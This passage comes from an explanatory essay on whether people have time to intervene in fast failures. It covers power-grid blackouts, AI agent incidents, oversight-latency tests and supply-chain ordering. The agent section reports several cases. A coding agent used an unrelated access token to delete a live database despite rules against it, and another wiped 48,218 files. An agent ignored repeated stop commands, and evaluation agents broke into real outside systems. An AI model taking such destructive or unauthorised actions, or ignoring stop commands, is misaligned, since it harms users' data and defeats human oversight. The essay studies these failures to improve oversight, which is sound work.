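The first reserve only needs to stop the frequency from falling. The slower reserves bring it back to 50 Hz and free the fast reserve for the next failure.

To estimate how large a loss the fast reserve can handle, suppose it replaces the missing power at a steady pace over 30 seconds. The frequency then falls by its initial rate of fall times 15 seconds. If a grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 1% of its capacity, the frequency falls by about 0.9 Hz in total, though less in practice, partly because motors use less power as they slow down. If the grid loses 10%, the frequency reaches 47.5 Hz in a little over 4 seconds, when the reserve has replaced only about a seventh of the missing power. An operator who took 30 seconds, like the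 one who shut down the Salem reactor, would also be far too late.

For such large losses, grids have an automatic safeguard called *load shedding*. When the frequency falls below a set level, relays disconnect a group of customers, and if it keeps falling, they disconnect more. This deliberately blacks out some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

The relays also take time to respond. In South Australia, the relays and their switches need 150 to 250 milliseconds. If the frequency is falling at 0.625 Hz per second, it drops another 0.16 Hz in 250 milliseconds, which hardly matters. At 6 Hz per second, it drops another 1.5 Hz, so load shedding triggered at 49 Hz takes effect only at 47.5 Hz.

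### Great Britain: load shedding works

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, but the disturbance made the control system of the Hornsea offshore wind farm unstable, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station shut down. Many small generators also disconnected. Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 megawatts (MW), while its operator had fast reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW.

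The frequency was now falling by more than 0.125 Hz a second. Some older small generators were set to disconnect at that rate because their designers took it as a sign that a generator had been cut off from the main grid. Another 350 to 430 MW of generation disconnected for this reason, although it had not been cut off.

The reserves stopped the fall in frequency after 25 seconds, at 49.1 Hz, but Utility Week's *Frequency response performance 'inadequate'* (2020) reports that providers due to respond within ten seconds delivered 14% less than they should have. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down, and more small generators disconnected as the frequency reached 49 Hz.

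When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers. According to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*, this happened within 80 seconds of the lightning strike. The frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds. Operators then called up more generation and returned the grid to 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

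Load shedding prevented a wider blackout but relieved the transmission grid less than expected. It cut off 892 MW of demand on the local networks, yet the transmission grid's load fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generators stopped at the same time, but it couldn't establish why.

The grid recovered sooner than some of the services that depended on it. As the frequency fell below 49 Hz, 29 trains shut down automatically, and 22 of them could not restart until a technician reset them. The railways cancelled 371 train services.

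### South Australia: load shedding is too slow

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) report *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) lists six voltage dips within about a minute and a half. Wind turbines are built to stay connected through such dips, but many had a setting that reduced or stopped their output after too many dips in two minutes. The limit was two at some wind farms. AEMO didn't know about the setting because it wasn't in the computer models the wind farms had provided.

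Nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds, eight of them because of this setting. More power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to fill the gap. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, the main link between the two states became unstable and its protection system disconnected it. South Australia lost about 900 MW of imports, roughly half of what its customers were using.

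The frequency then fell at about 6 Hz a second, twice as fast as load shedding could handle. Half a second after the separation, it fell below 47 Hz and the remaining large generators began to shut down. All 850,000 customers lost power.

The same link had failed before after a sudden loss of generation, and each time load shedding had prevented a statewide blackout. For each case, AEMO gives the energy stored in the spinning machines (H·S in the formula) and the peak flow on the link, so we can calculate how fast the frequency should have fallen.

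| Date | Stored energy (MW-seconds) | Imports lost (MW) | Calculated fall (Hz a second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 10,693 | 950 | 2.2 | Load shedding worked |
| March 2004 | 7,617 | 825 | 2.7 | Load shedding worked |
| March 2005 | 11,127 | 900 | 2.0 | Load shedding worked |
| September 2016 | 3,000 | 890 | 7.4 | Total blackout |

The figure for 2016 is higher than the 6 Hz a second AEMO reports, perhaps because the stored-energy figure excludes customers' spinning motors. In the three earlier cases, frequency fell by less than 3 Hz a second, the fastest fall that load shedding could reliably stop in AEMO's simulations. The state lost about the same amount of imported power in all four cases, but it had far less inertia in 2016.

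More inertia might not have prevented the 2016 blackout. AEMO calculated that even if load shedding had cut off 60% of demand in time, the remaining 800 MW could still have been too much for the generators left in the state. It also found that the link to Victoria would have held if the wind farms hadn't cut their output. The unknown setting that caused those cuts therefore looks like a more important cause than low inertia, which left too little time for load shedding.

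Load shedding can also fail in a small area that loses too much of its supply at once. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that lost its connections to the rest of the grid after an overloaded line disconnected. Load shedding couldn't make up for the shortage, and the area collapsed immediately.

### Spain and Portugal: a voltage failure

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people, started when voltage rose too high. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends heavily on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, and too much of it raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can *shunt reactors*, large coils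 that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, calls this the first blackout of its kind in the European power system. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the full report's account of the half hour before the blackout. Power began to swing back and forth across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected transmission lines, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the swings. By 12:32 the voltage on the main Spanish network had settled below 420 kilovolts, the usual European upper limit.

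Then the voltage started to rise. Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The rising voltage also made small rooftop solar systems disconnect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise |
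| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current links to Spain's neighbours have disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. The second loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second after that. Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but some generators were allowed to disconnect above that voltage. Others disconnected before the rules allowed. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the panel's earlier factual report gave no known reason for the two disconnections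 near Badajoz.

Operators had 79 seconds from the start of the voltage rise until Spain and Portugal fell out of step, and only 22 seconds from the first large disconnection. They still had shunt reactors available, though accounts differ on how many. The panel found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, which left about 42% unused. Operators had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them by hand. If this took them two minutes from the start of the rise, their time margin was minus 41 seconds.

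According to the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse. The companies involved disagree about who should have provided it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that shunt reactors can't replace the continuous voltage control that the rules required from some power stations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two power companies paid for, puts more emphasis on the grid's reliance on manual switching and its shortage of fast voltage-control equipment. The panel's findings support parts of both arguments, since conventional power stations didn't control the voltage effectively and operators couldn't switch the reactors fast enough.

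Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on transmission lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which can raise the voltage further. EPRI also warns that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from Britain's energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with "significantly higher inertia values". Unlike South Australia, which needed more time before the frequency collapsed, Spain needed a way to lower the voltage.

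### What operators can do beforehand

Operators have to do most of their work against fast failures before the failures begin. The usual rule is to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss in Australia, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) aims to make the grid ready for another within 30 minutes. People can work to that deadline if failures usually come one at a time.

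A storm can cause many failures together. South Australia had five line faults in 87 seconds, which left operators no time to prepare between faults. If serious failures instead happened independently, once every ten days on average, the chance of a second within 30 minutes of the first would be only about 0.2%.

The 30-minute rule works better for slower problems. About 40 minutes before the South Australian blackout, wind output dropped and the flow on the link from Victoria rose about 160 MW above its secure limit. The dispatch system called up other generation and brought the flow back under the limit within 15 minutes.

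Operators can also limit how much a grid depends on one link. After the blackout, AEMO restricted flows from Victoria so that losing the link alone wouldn't make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. With the inertia South Australia had on the day of the blackout, the limit would have been 360 MW, but the link was carrying about 500 MW before the wind farms failed.

That limit alone might not have prevented the blackout. If imports had started at 360 MW and the wind farms had still cut 456 MW, the flow would have risen to about 816 MW. Losing the link at that point would have made the frequency fall by 6.8 Hz a second. AEMO also required a minimum number of conventional generators to stay running, and several wind farms changed the setting that had made them cut their output. Running local generators can cost more than importing power.

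In February 2016, *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016), by AEMO and the state's transmission network owner, ElectraNet, warned that the state had become more vulnerable to rapid frequency changes if it separated from the rest of the grid. At 8:30 on the morning of the blackout, AEMO assessed the weather using forecasts of gusts up to 120 kilometres an hour. From 12:57, more than three hours before the collapse, new forecasts raised this to 140, but AEMO didn't revisit its assessment.

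AEMO says the new forecast wouldn't have changed its decision, and its simulations suggest that preparing for the loss of several vulnerable lines wouldn't have prevented the blackout. Nobody had forecast tornadoes. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Fact sheet* nevertheless finds that AEMO failed to take all reasonable steps to stay informed about abnormal conditions, though it didn't breach its core duties for managing grid security.

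In Spain, the decisions that mattered most were probably made the day before the blackout. EPRI reports that one generator became unavailable that night and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled generators that could control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Gas-fired stations start too slowly to help much once the grid is in trouble, but EPRI asks why operators didn't bring in hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to reduce power swings.

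Spanish operators took more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage during the morning, according to EPRI. If they spread these evenly over four hours, they acted about every 2.4 minutes. Computer tools that check whether a grid is secure often run only every 5 or 10 minutes, so operators could have acted two to four times between checks. EPRI doesn't know which tools the Spanish control room had, but acting this often makes it hard to see what each action has done.

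People also have months or years to check equipment settings before a failure, but they can't correct thousands of them during a collapse that lasts seconds. In all three countries, devices meant to protect individual generators disconnected them when the grid needed their power, much as trading firms removed buyers from the market by pausing separately during the 2010 flash crash. British companies were already replacing the oversensitive settings on small generators in 2019 but hadn't finished. Some Spanish power stations appeared to use the manufacturer's default settings for voltage control.

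### Restarting a grid

People have much more control over how a grid recovers than over how it collapses. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators either begin with a few that can start on their own or bring in power from a neighbouring grid. They use this power to start larger stations and reconnect customers in small groups.

Reconnecting customers too quickly can cause another collapse. Suppose operators have restarted 100 MW of generators with an H of 4 seconds, then connect customers who need 10 MW more than the generators are producing. The frequency falls by 0.625 Hz a second, the same rate as in a large grid that had lost 10% of its capacity. In Britain in 2019, two local network companies reconnected customers before the grid operator told them to, which Ofgem says could have jeopardised the recovery.

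South Australia's operators checked which parts of the network were safe and began the restart 12 minutes after the blackout. One of the two power stations under contract to restart the grid failed to do so because of the switching sequence staff used. Operators also had power from Victoria, and the first customers got electricity back by 7:00 p.m., less than three hours after losing it. By midnight, operators had restored 80% to 90% of the demand they could reconnect. The last customers waited until 11 October while crews bypassed the fallen lines.

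Spain and Portugal also needed outside help. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart several Spanish regions on their own failed, so operators had to reconnect them from neighbouring areas. Solar and wind generators that operators couldn't control made the small restarted grids unstable. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse.

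Grid operators need to talk to power stations and local network companies throughout a restart. During the Iberian restart, the grid operators' own phone systems kept working, but voice communications failed at some power stations and local network companies. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public networks.

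## Do AI agents leave people time to intervene?

AI agents have deleted live data in seconds, too fast for anyone to stop them. But in some of the most serious incidents of 2026, people had weeks or months to act and either misjudged the warning signs or never saw them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company.

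The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed. It searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also be used to delete data. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume holding the live database. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that no user had requested, but nothing enforced this rule.

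Someone watching the screen could have done very little, because Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation and a single command can't be interrupted partway through.

Crane noticed quickly and says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But he believed that Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, and that the command had therefore deleted them too. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

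Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive made contact on Sunday, and both said publicly that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Nearly all of the delay therefore came from finding out that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could do it. Suppose the deletion happened at 4 p.m. on Friday, the first customers arrived at 8 a.m. on Saturday, and the data came back at 4 p.m. on Sunday. The rental firms then had 16 hours before the disruption began, but recovery took 48, so the time margin for preventing it was 16 − 48 = −32 hours. If Railway had started its half-hour recovery as soon as Crane raised the alarm, the margin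 would have been more than 15 hours.

Another Railway customer seems to have received a less hopeful answer that month. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for any copy from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish what caused the deletion or whether an off-site copy existed. If one did, a customer who accepted such an answer would stop looking for it, and the loss could become permanent.

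Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard. After the incident, it extended this to deletions made through its programming interface. Someone who notices such a deletion within ten minutes, as Crane did, now has almost two days to reverse it.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS, where the customer and the hosting company both confirmed what happened. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer online. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, adds that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

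According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy certain files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, and the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. The old copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the developer's real files. The script followed the links and deleted what it found there. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, only 7,332 belonged to the old copy.

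The script deleted about 540 files a second on average. The Salem reactor operator took about 30 seconds to respond to an emergency he had trained for. If the developer had stopped the script that quickly, it would already have deleted about 16,000 files. The agent wrote a message telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the script also damaged Git's local history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it had lost their contents. The developer admitted he had no current copy of the project on another machine. At PocketOS, a faster deletion could be reversed because Railway had a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

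### How often is there no time to stop an agent?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in 695 incidents. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. To find those involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked news reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

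The paper defines agents broadly, including chatbots and voice assistants. It classifies 453 incidents as low autonomy because a person took part in everything the system did. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person mainly delegated, approved or watched.

The researchers derived 12 types of failure from the incidents themselves, and one incident could belong to several. Two of them independently classified 139 incidents to check that the categories were clear. Their agreement on the failure types, measured by a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. Four of the types concern what happens once something has gone wrong:

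| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it has further effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over control fails | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody can properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

There was no time to intervene in about 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones, 60 cases in total. The PocketOS deletion is one of them. In another, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to trick a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The system did not require a person to approve the export, and it logged the export only after the data had left.

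Among all 695 incidents, unnoticed errors were more than twice as common as failures that left no time to intervene. Among high-autonomy incidents, failures that left no time to intervene were more common. This fits the idea that agents acting alone do their damage before people can respond, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates. Journalists are more likely to report a database deleted in nine seconds than one that an agent slowly filled with errors. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so the comparison partly reflects the difference between older and newer systems.

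Their search also missed some incidents. When they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all those that qualified. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, which suggests the categories are more reliable than the counts.

Incident databases also rarely include successful interventions. If a user stops an agent before it does damage, the user usually has nothing to report, so nobody can use these records to calculate how often people intervene in time. Neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. If the databases recorded when each failure began, when someone noticed it and when the agent stopped, researchers could estimate time margins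 across many incidents.

Early reports can also leave a lasting mistake in the record. Wang and colleagues use the PocketOS backups to illustrate how an action can destroy the means of undoing it. On the Saturday, Crane believed the data could not be restored, but Railway recovered it the next day.

### When a stop command fails

The 42 failed attempts to stop or hand over show that having time to act isn't enough if the controls don't work. In one, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw start deleting e-mails from her inbox in bulk. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued. She had to shut the program down at her computer, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails.

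She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do. The remaining delay came from using a stop command that the agent could ignore and from walking to a control that would work regardless. An agent receives a typed command the same way it receives its other instructions, so the command works only if the agent processes it and complies. Ending the program doesn't depend on the agent complying.

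The same problem can occur in an organisation. An Australian telecommunications company had a program that sent technicians to faults. It began sending them unnecessarily and continued while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the program wouldn't have recalled technicians already on the road, so the cost grew the longer it kept running.

According to Wang and colleagues, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they used to direct the system, for example through an administrator or a second device. In 2017, police had to enter a man's flat and unplug an Amazon Alexa speaker that was playing music at full volume at two in the morning. He was away and couldn't stop it from his phone. Response latency should include the time needed to reach such a control, which a test of the stop command alone would miss.

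### The OpenAI evaluation incident

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out difficult cybersecurity tasks, some of the agents broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident developed over weeks. Raftari (2026) reconstructs the sequence in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, mostly from the companies' own reports.

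| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | An internal OpenAI team has seen agents with access they should not have |
| 27 June | Monitoring detects agents scanning a network, but the evaluation continues |
| Between then and early July | The agents' activity causes an outage; responders repair the damage, and security evaluations resume |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
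| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the events at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The outside harm began 45 days after 26 May, and OpenAI made the connection after 55 days, so its time margin was no better than −10 days. Counting from the warning on 27 June gives the same margin (13 − 23 = −10). By the time OpenAI made the connection, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

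OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation without knowing about Hugging Face. It had a warning on 27 June and 13 days to act on it. But the warning was probably easier to misread at the time than it seems now. The agents' task was to find security weaknesses, so some probing was normal, and staff would have needed to notice that it was happening in the wrong place. The published timeline also leaves out any similar warnings that turned out to be harmless.

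Raftari also blames divided responsibility. Different teams ran the evaluations, the research computers and corporate security, and each saw only part of the problem. Responders to the outage removed the compromised software and cancelled its credentials, but nobody put the earlier signs together before the evaluations resumed. The response resembled that of Knight Capital's technicians, who tried to repair the system without first stopping it.

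Anthropic took months to find one incident involving its own models. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation had reached real outside systems. Its review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions. At one minute per session, one person would need 294 eight-hour days to read them, so a review of this size has to rely heavily on automated searches. The review missed a January incident because it left out some sessions. Anthropic found the incident only after examining those sessions, and Reuters reported the disclosure on 9 September, more than seven months after the incident.

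Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. These decisions could help prevent later incidents, but they came long after the January incident had ended.

Google's Gemini model accessed the systems of three real organisations during evaluations in May, and the company said that the model stopped by itself each time. These stops involved no human delay, but they came too late to prevent the access itself, though they may have prevented further damage. Google has published much less about these cases than OpenAI has about its own, so outsiders can't tell how long the access lasted.

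### Raftari's test

Raftari proposes a test for whether human oversight of an agent is fast enough. Evaluators measure the shortest time in which the agent reaches a harmful effect and compare it with the time people and systems need to raise an alert, decide, and stop the agent. They do this under a realistic workload, with many agents running at once. Written in the same way as the rules for chemical plants and reactors, the condition is

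shortest observed time to harm > alert time + decision time + stop time

If an agent fails the test, something has to pause consequential actions before they take effect, because monitoring afterwards can't prevent the harm.

Using the shortest time is an improvement on using the average, but the shortest *observed* time depends on how often evaluators run the test. Suppose times to harm are lognormal, with a median of 10 minutes and a log standard deviation of 1. The median result for the shortest time would be:

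| Number of runs | Shortest time to harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes 14 seconds |
| 100 | 51 seconds |
| 1,000 | 25 seconds |

A team that needed 40 seconds to alert, decide and stop the agent would probably pass after 100 runs and fail after 1,000, with the same agent and the same staff. A company that runs an agent a million times will see faster failures than any in these tests. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of runs. A pass means little if that number is small compared with the number of times people will use the agent.

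The realistic workload matters because alerts can form a queue. Suppose one person handles alerts in two minutes on average, or 30 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and the handling times vary randomly too, a standard queueing model gives

average time from alert to completed response = 1 / (30 − alerts per hour) hours

With 10 alerts an hour, the average response time, including waiting, is 3 minutes. It rises to 6 minutes with 20 alerts an hour and to 30 minutes with 28, although the person works just as fast. A drill with one agent and one alert would measure only about two minutes, because the alert would not have to wait.

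Alert time also has to be measured from the start of the failure. In the OpenAI case, counting from when staff recognised the incident would have left out 55 days. Raftari's other proposals include measuring how long staff take to detect a violation, and setting in advance the conditions under which they must stop a run. Raftari expects that setting these conditions and putting one person in charge of the response would shorten the time from detection to containment, but presents this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

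### How quickly can software stop an agent?

A central system that let a company stop any agent's model output within 30 seconds of a halt order would have been too slow for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. In the 103-second case, it would have left people 73 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and give the order.

Stopping a model's output may not stop what the model has already started. In the 103-second case, a script was deleting the files and could have continued without the model unless the halt also ended the script. In the Hugging Face incident, a 30-second halt would have been more than fast enough, since OpenAI had 13 days after the June warning, but no one decided to order it.

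Software can also detect and respond to incidents without waiting for a person. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's work after each step, using rules written by a developer. Each rule names the tool that activates it, such as a tool that runs Python code. The rule also describes an incident in ordinary language, for example that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and gives the remedy, which in this case is to delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed.

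When a step triggers a rule, the agent inspects its surroundings and judges whether they fit the rule's description. If they do, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR with three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The table gives the times, in seconds, that they measured for tasks that led to an incident.

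| Agent | Carrying out the task | Recognising the incident | Applying the remedy | Recognition and remedy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Simulated home | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 37.7 |

These times are close to what a trained operator might achieve in a familiar emergency, and AIR can respond this quickly for many agents at once without lapses in attention. Writing the new rule took another 36 to 94 seconds, but that delay matters less because the remedy was already complete.

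AIR couldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion, even if it were ten times faster. It checks only after a step is complete, and the agent deleted the database in one step. It also couldn't stop a script from deleting 55,550 files if the agent ran the script as a single step. AIR is more useful when the damage takes several steps, or when the first step creates a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. For example, if an agent copies a password file into a public folder, nothing irreversible has happened until somebody reads the file.

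The researchers tested the code agent on 25 kinds of risky behaviour and considered the consequences irreversible in 18 of them, including reading, posting and deleting sensitive files. AIR repaired all 122 incidents that occurred in the other seven. In the deletion tests, the agent deleted files in eight tasks. AIR detected all eight cases and produced a rule each time that would block a repeat, but it couldn't restore the files.

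AIR also raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, which leaves little evidence about normal browser use. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the test collections' descriptions of the risks. Rules written by GPT-5 detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the kind of agent. Detection will probably be worse for failures that nobody has described in advance. AIR relies on the agent to judge its own work, so a misunderstanding that causes an incident could also keep the agent from recognising it.

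The checks made safe tasks in the simulated home and the browser take 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks on a smaller, faster model and briefly delaying the agent's next step so that the check can finish first. The delay would stop an agent from adding to a mistake it had just made. Protecting data that a single command can delete would still require checking the command before it runs or keeping a copy where the agent can't reach it.

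## Why can slow systems also go uncorrected?

Logistics planning gives people much more time than a power grid or a trading system does. Planning software forecasts demand for a product, compares it with the stock, and proposes an order. Before any goods move, a planner can read the proposal, simulate it against last year's sales, and change or delete it. Companies still end up with warehouses full of goods they can't sell, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did.

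### Following a bad order

Suppose a shoe company's software orders 10,000 too many pairs of one model. Each pair costs $20 to make, including $6 for materials, and another $1 to ship. The company can sell the extra pairs for $10 each.

| Week | Where the order is | What a planner can still do | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the forecast | Change the number | Almost nothing |
| 1 | Waiting to go to the factory | Delete it | Almost nothing |
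| 4 | The factory has bought materials | Cancel and pay for the materials | $60,000 |
| 12 | The factory has made the shoes | Sell them off near the factory | $100,000 |
| 18 | In the company's warehouse | Sell them off there | $110,000 |

Deleting the order in week 1 takes a minute. But the shoes reach shops in about week 20, and it may take four more weeks of poor sales before anyone can tell that there are too many. If cancelling is cheap only until week 4, the time margin is 4 − 24 = −20 weeks.

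Slowing everything down wouldn't help. If each step took twice as long, the planner would have eight weeks to cancel but would discover the mistake after 48 weeks, so the margin would be −40 weeks. Slowness is only useful if evidence of a mistake arrives before the goods. A planner can get such evidence by comparing the order with what shops have already asked for, or with the most the company has sold of a similar shoe. A simulation helps less if it uses the same wrong forecast as the order.

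### Why the spare time is often wasted

Small errors are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 20, and the software orders 110 each week. After one week, the 10-unit error is half the size of a typical random fluctuation. After 16 weeks, the standard error of the average has fallen to 5 units, half the size of the ordering error, which is roughly when a careful analyst would start to believe the error is real. An error of 50 units a week would stand out almost at once.

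Meanwhile the shop keeps ordering. After 16 weeks it has 160 units too many. If deliveries take 12 weeks, another 120 excess units are already on their way, so someone who looks only at the shelves will see little more than half of the excess.

John Sterman of MIT illustrates the mistake with a diner in a restaurant. If the diner orders whenever he is hungry and forgets what he has already ordered, he will order again each time the waiter passes until the first meal arrives. The other meals he ordered will then arrive too.

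### The beer distribution game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) tested whether people make this mistake when they manage stock. Four players ran a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each filled orders from the next player down the chain and ordered from the next one up. Orders took three or four weeks of game time to arrive, or longer if the supplier had run out. A case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case cost $1.

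Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer could see what customers bought, and the players weren't allowed to talk to one another.

Sterman collected records from 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable bookkeeping, which had 44 players. Teams' costs averaged ten times a benchmark, the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulations with the same limited information. Sterman couldn't calculate the true optimum, so the best possible cost may be even lower. The discarded games tended to have somewhat higher costs, so the full group probably did worse than these 11 teams.

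Customer demand rose by four cases, but the factory's weekly orders rose by 28 on average, from 4 to a peak of 32. They peaked around week 20, about 15 weeks after the only change in demand. By then many players had large backlogs, and a few weeks later they had far too much beer.

A short formula explained about 71% of the variation in the players' orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

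In the simulations, the best strategy was to try to correct the whole shortage each week and to take all the beer on order into account. The players took an average of 34% of the beer on order into account, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of it.

Suppose a factory manager is 30 cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and nothing else changes. With α and β both at 1, the manager orders 30 extra cases in the first week and none after that. With α at 0.65 and β at 0, which is close to how one player ordered, the manager orders about 20 extra cases a week for three weeks, about twice the shortage in total. That player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. In another team, a factory manager who fully counted the beer on order faced even larger swings in demand but ordered more steadily than the distributor.

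Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, and most drew a large rise followed by a fall. Some didn't believe him when he showed them the real figures. Players who make this mistake will try to forecast demand better, which won't help much if they keep ignoring their own orders.

The game is weaker evidence about what people do when they have plenty of time. A session lasted about 90 minutes and covered some 36 weeks, so players had at most two and a half minutes per decision. Sterman thought it implausible that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suspected that the problem arises across whole industries, where each firm knows its own orders but not its competitors'. For example, ten developers could each reasonably start one office building, then learn two years later that the city needed only three.

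### How order swings grow along a supply chain

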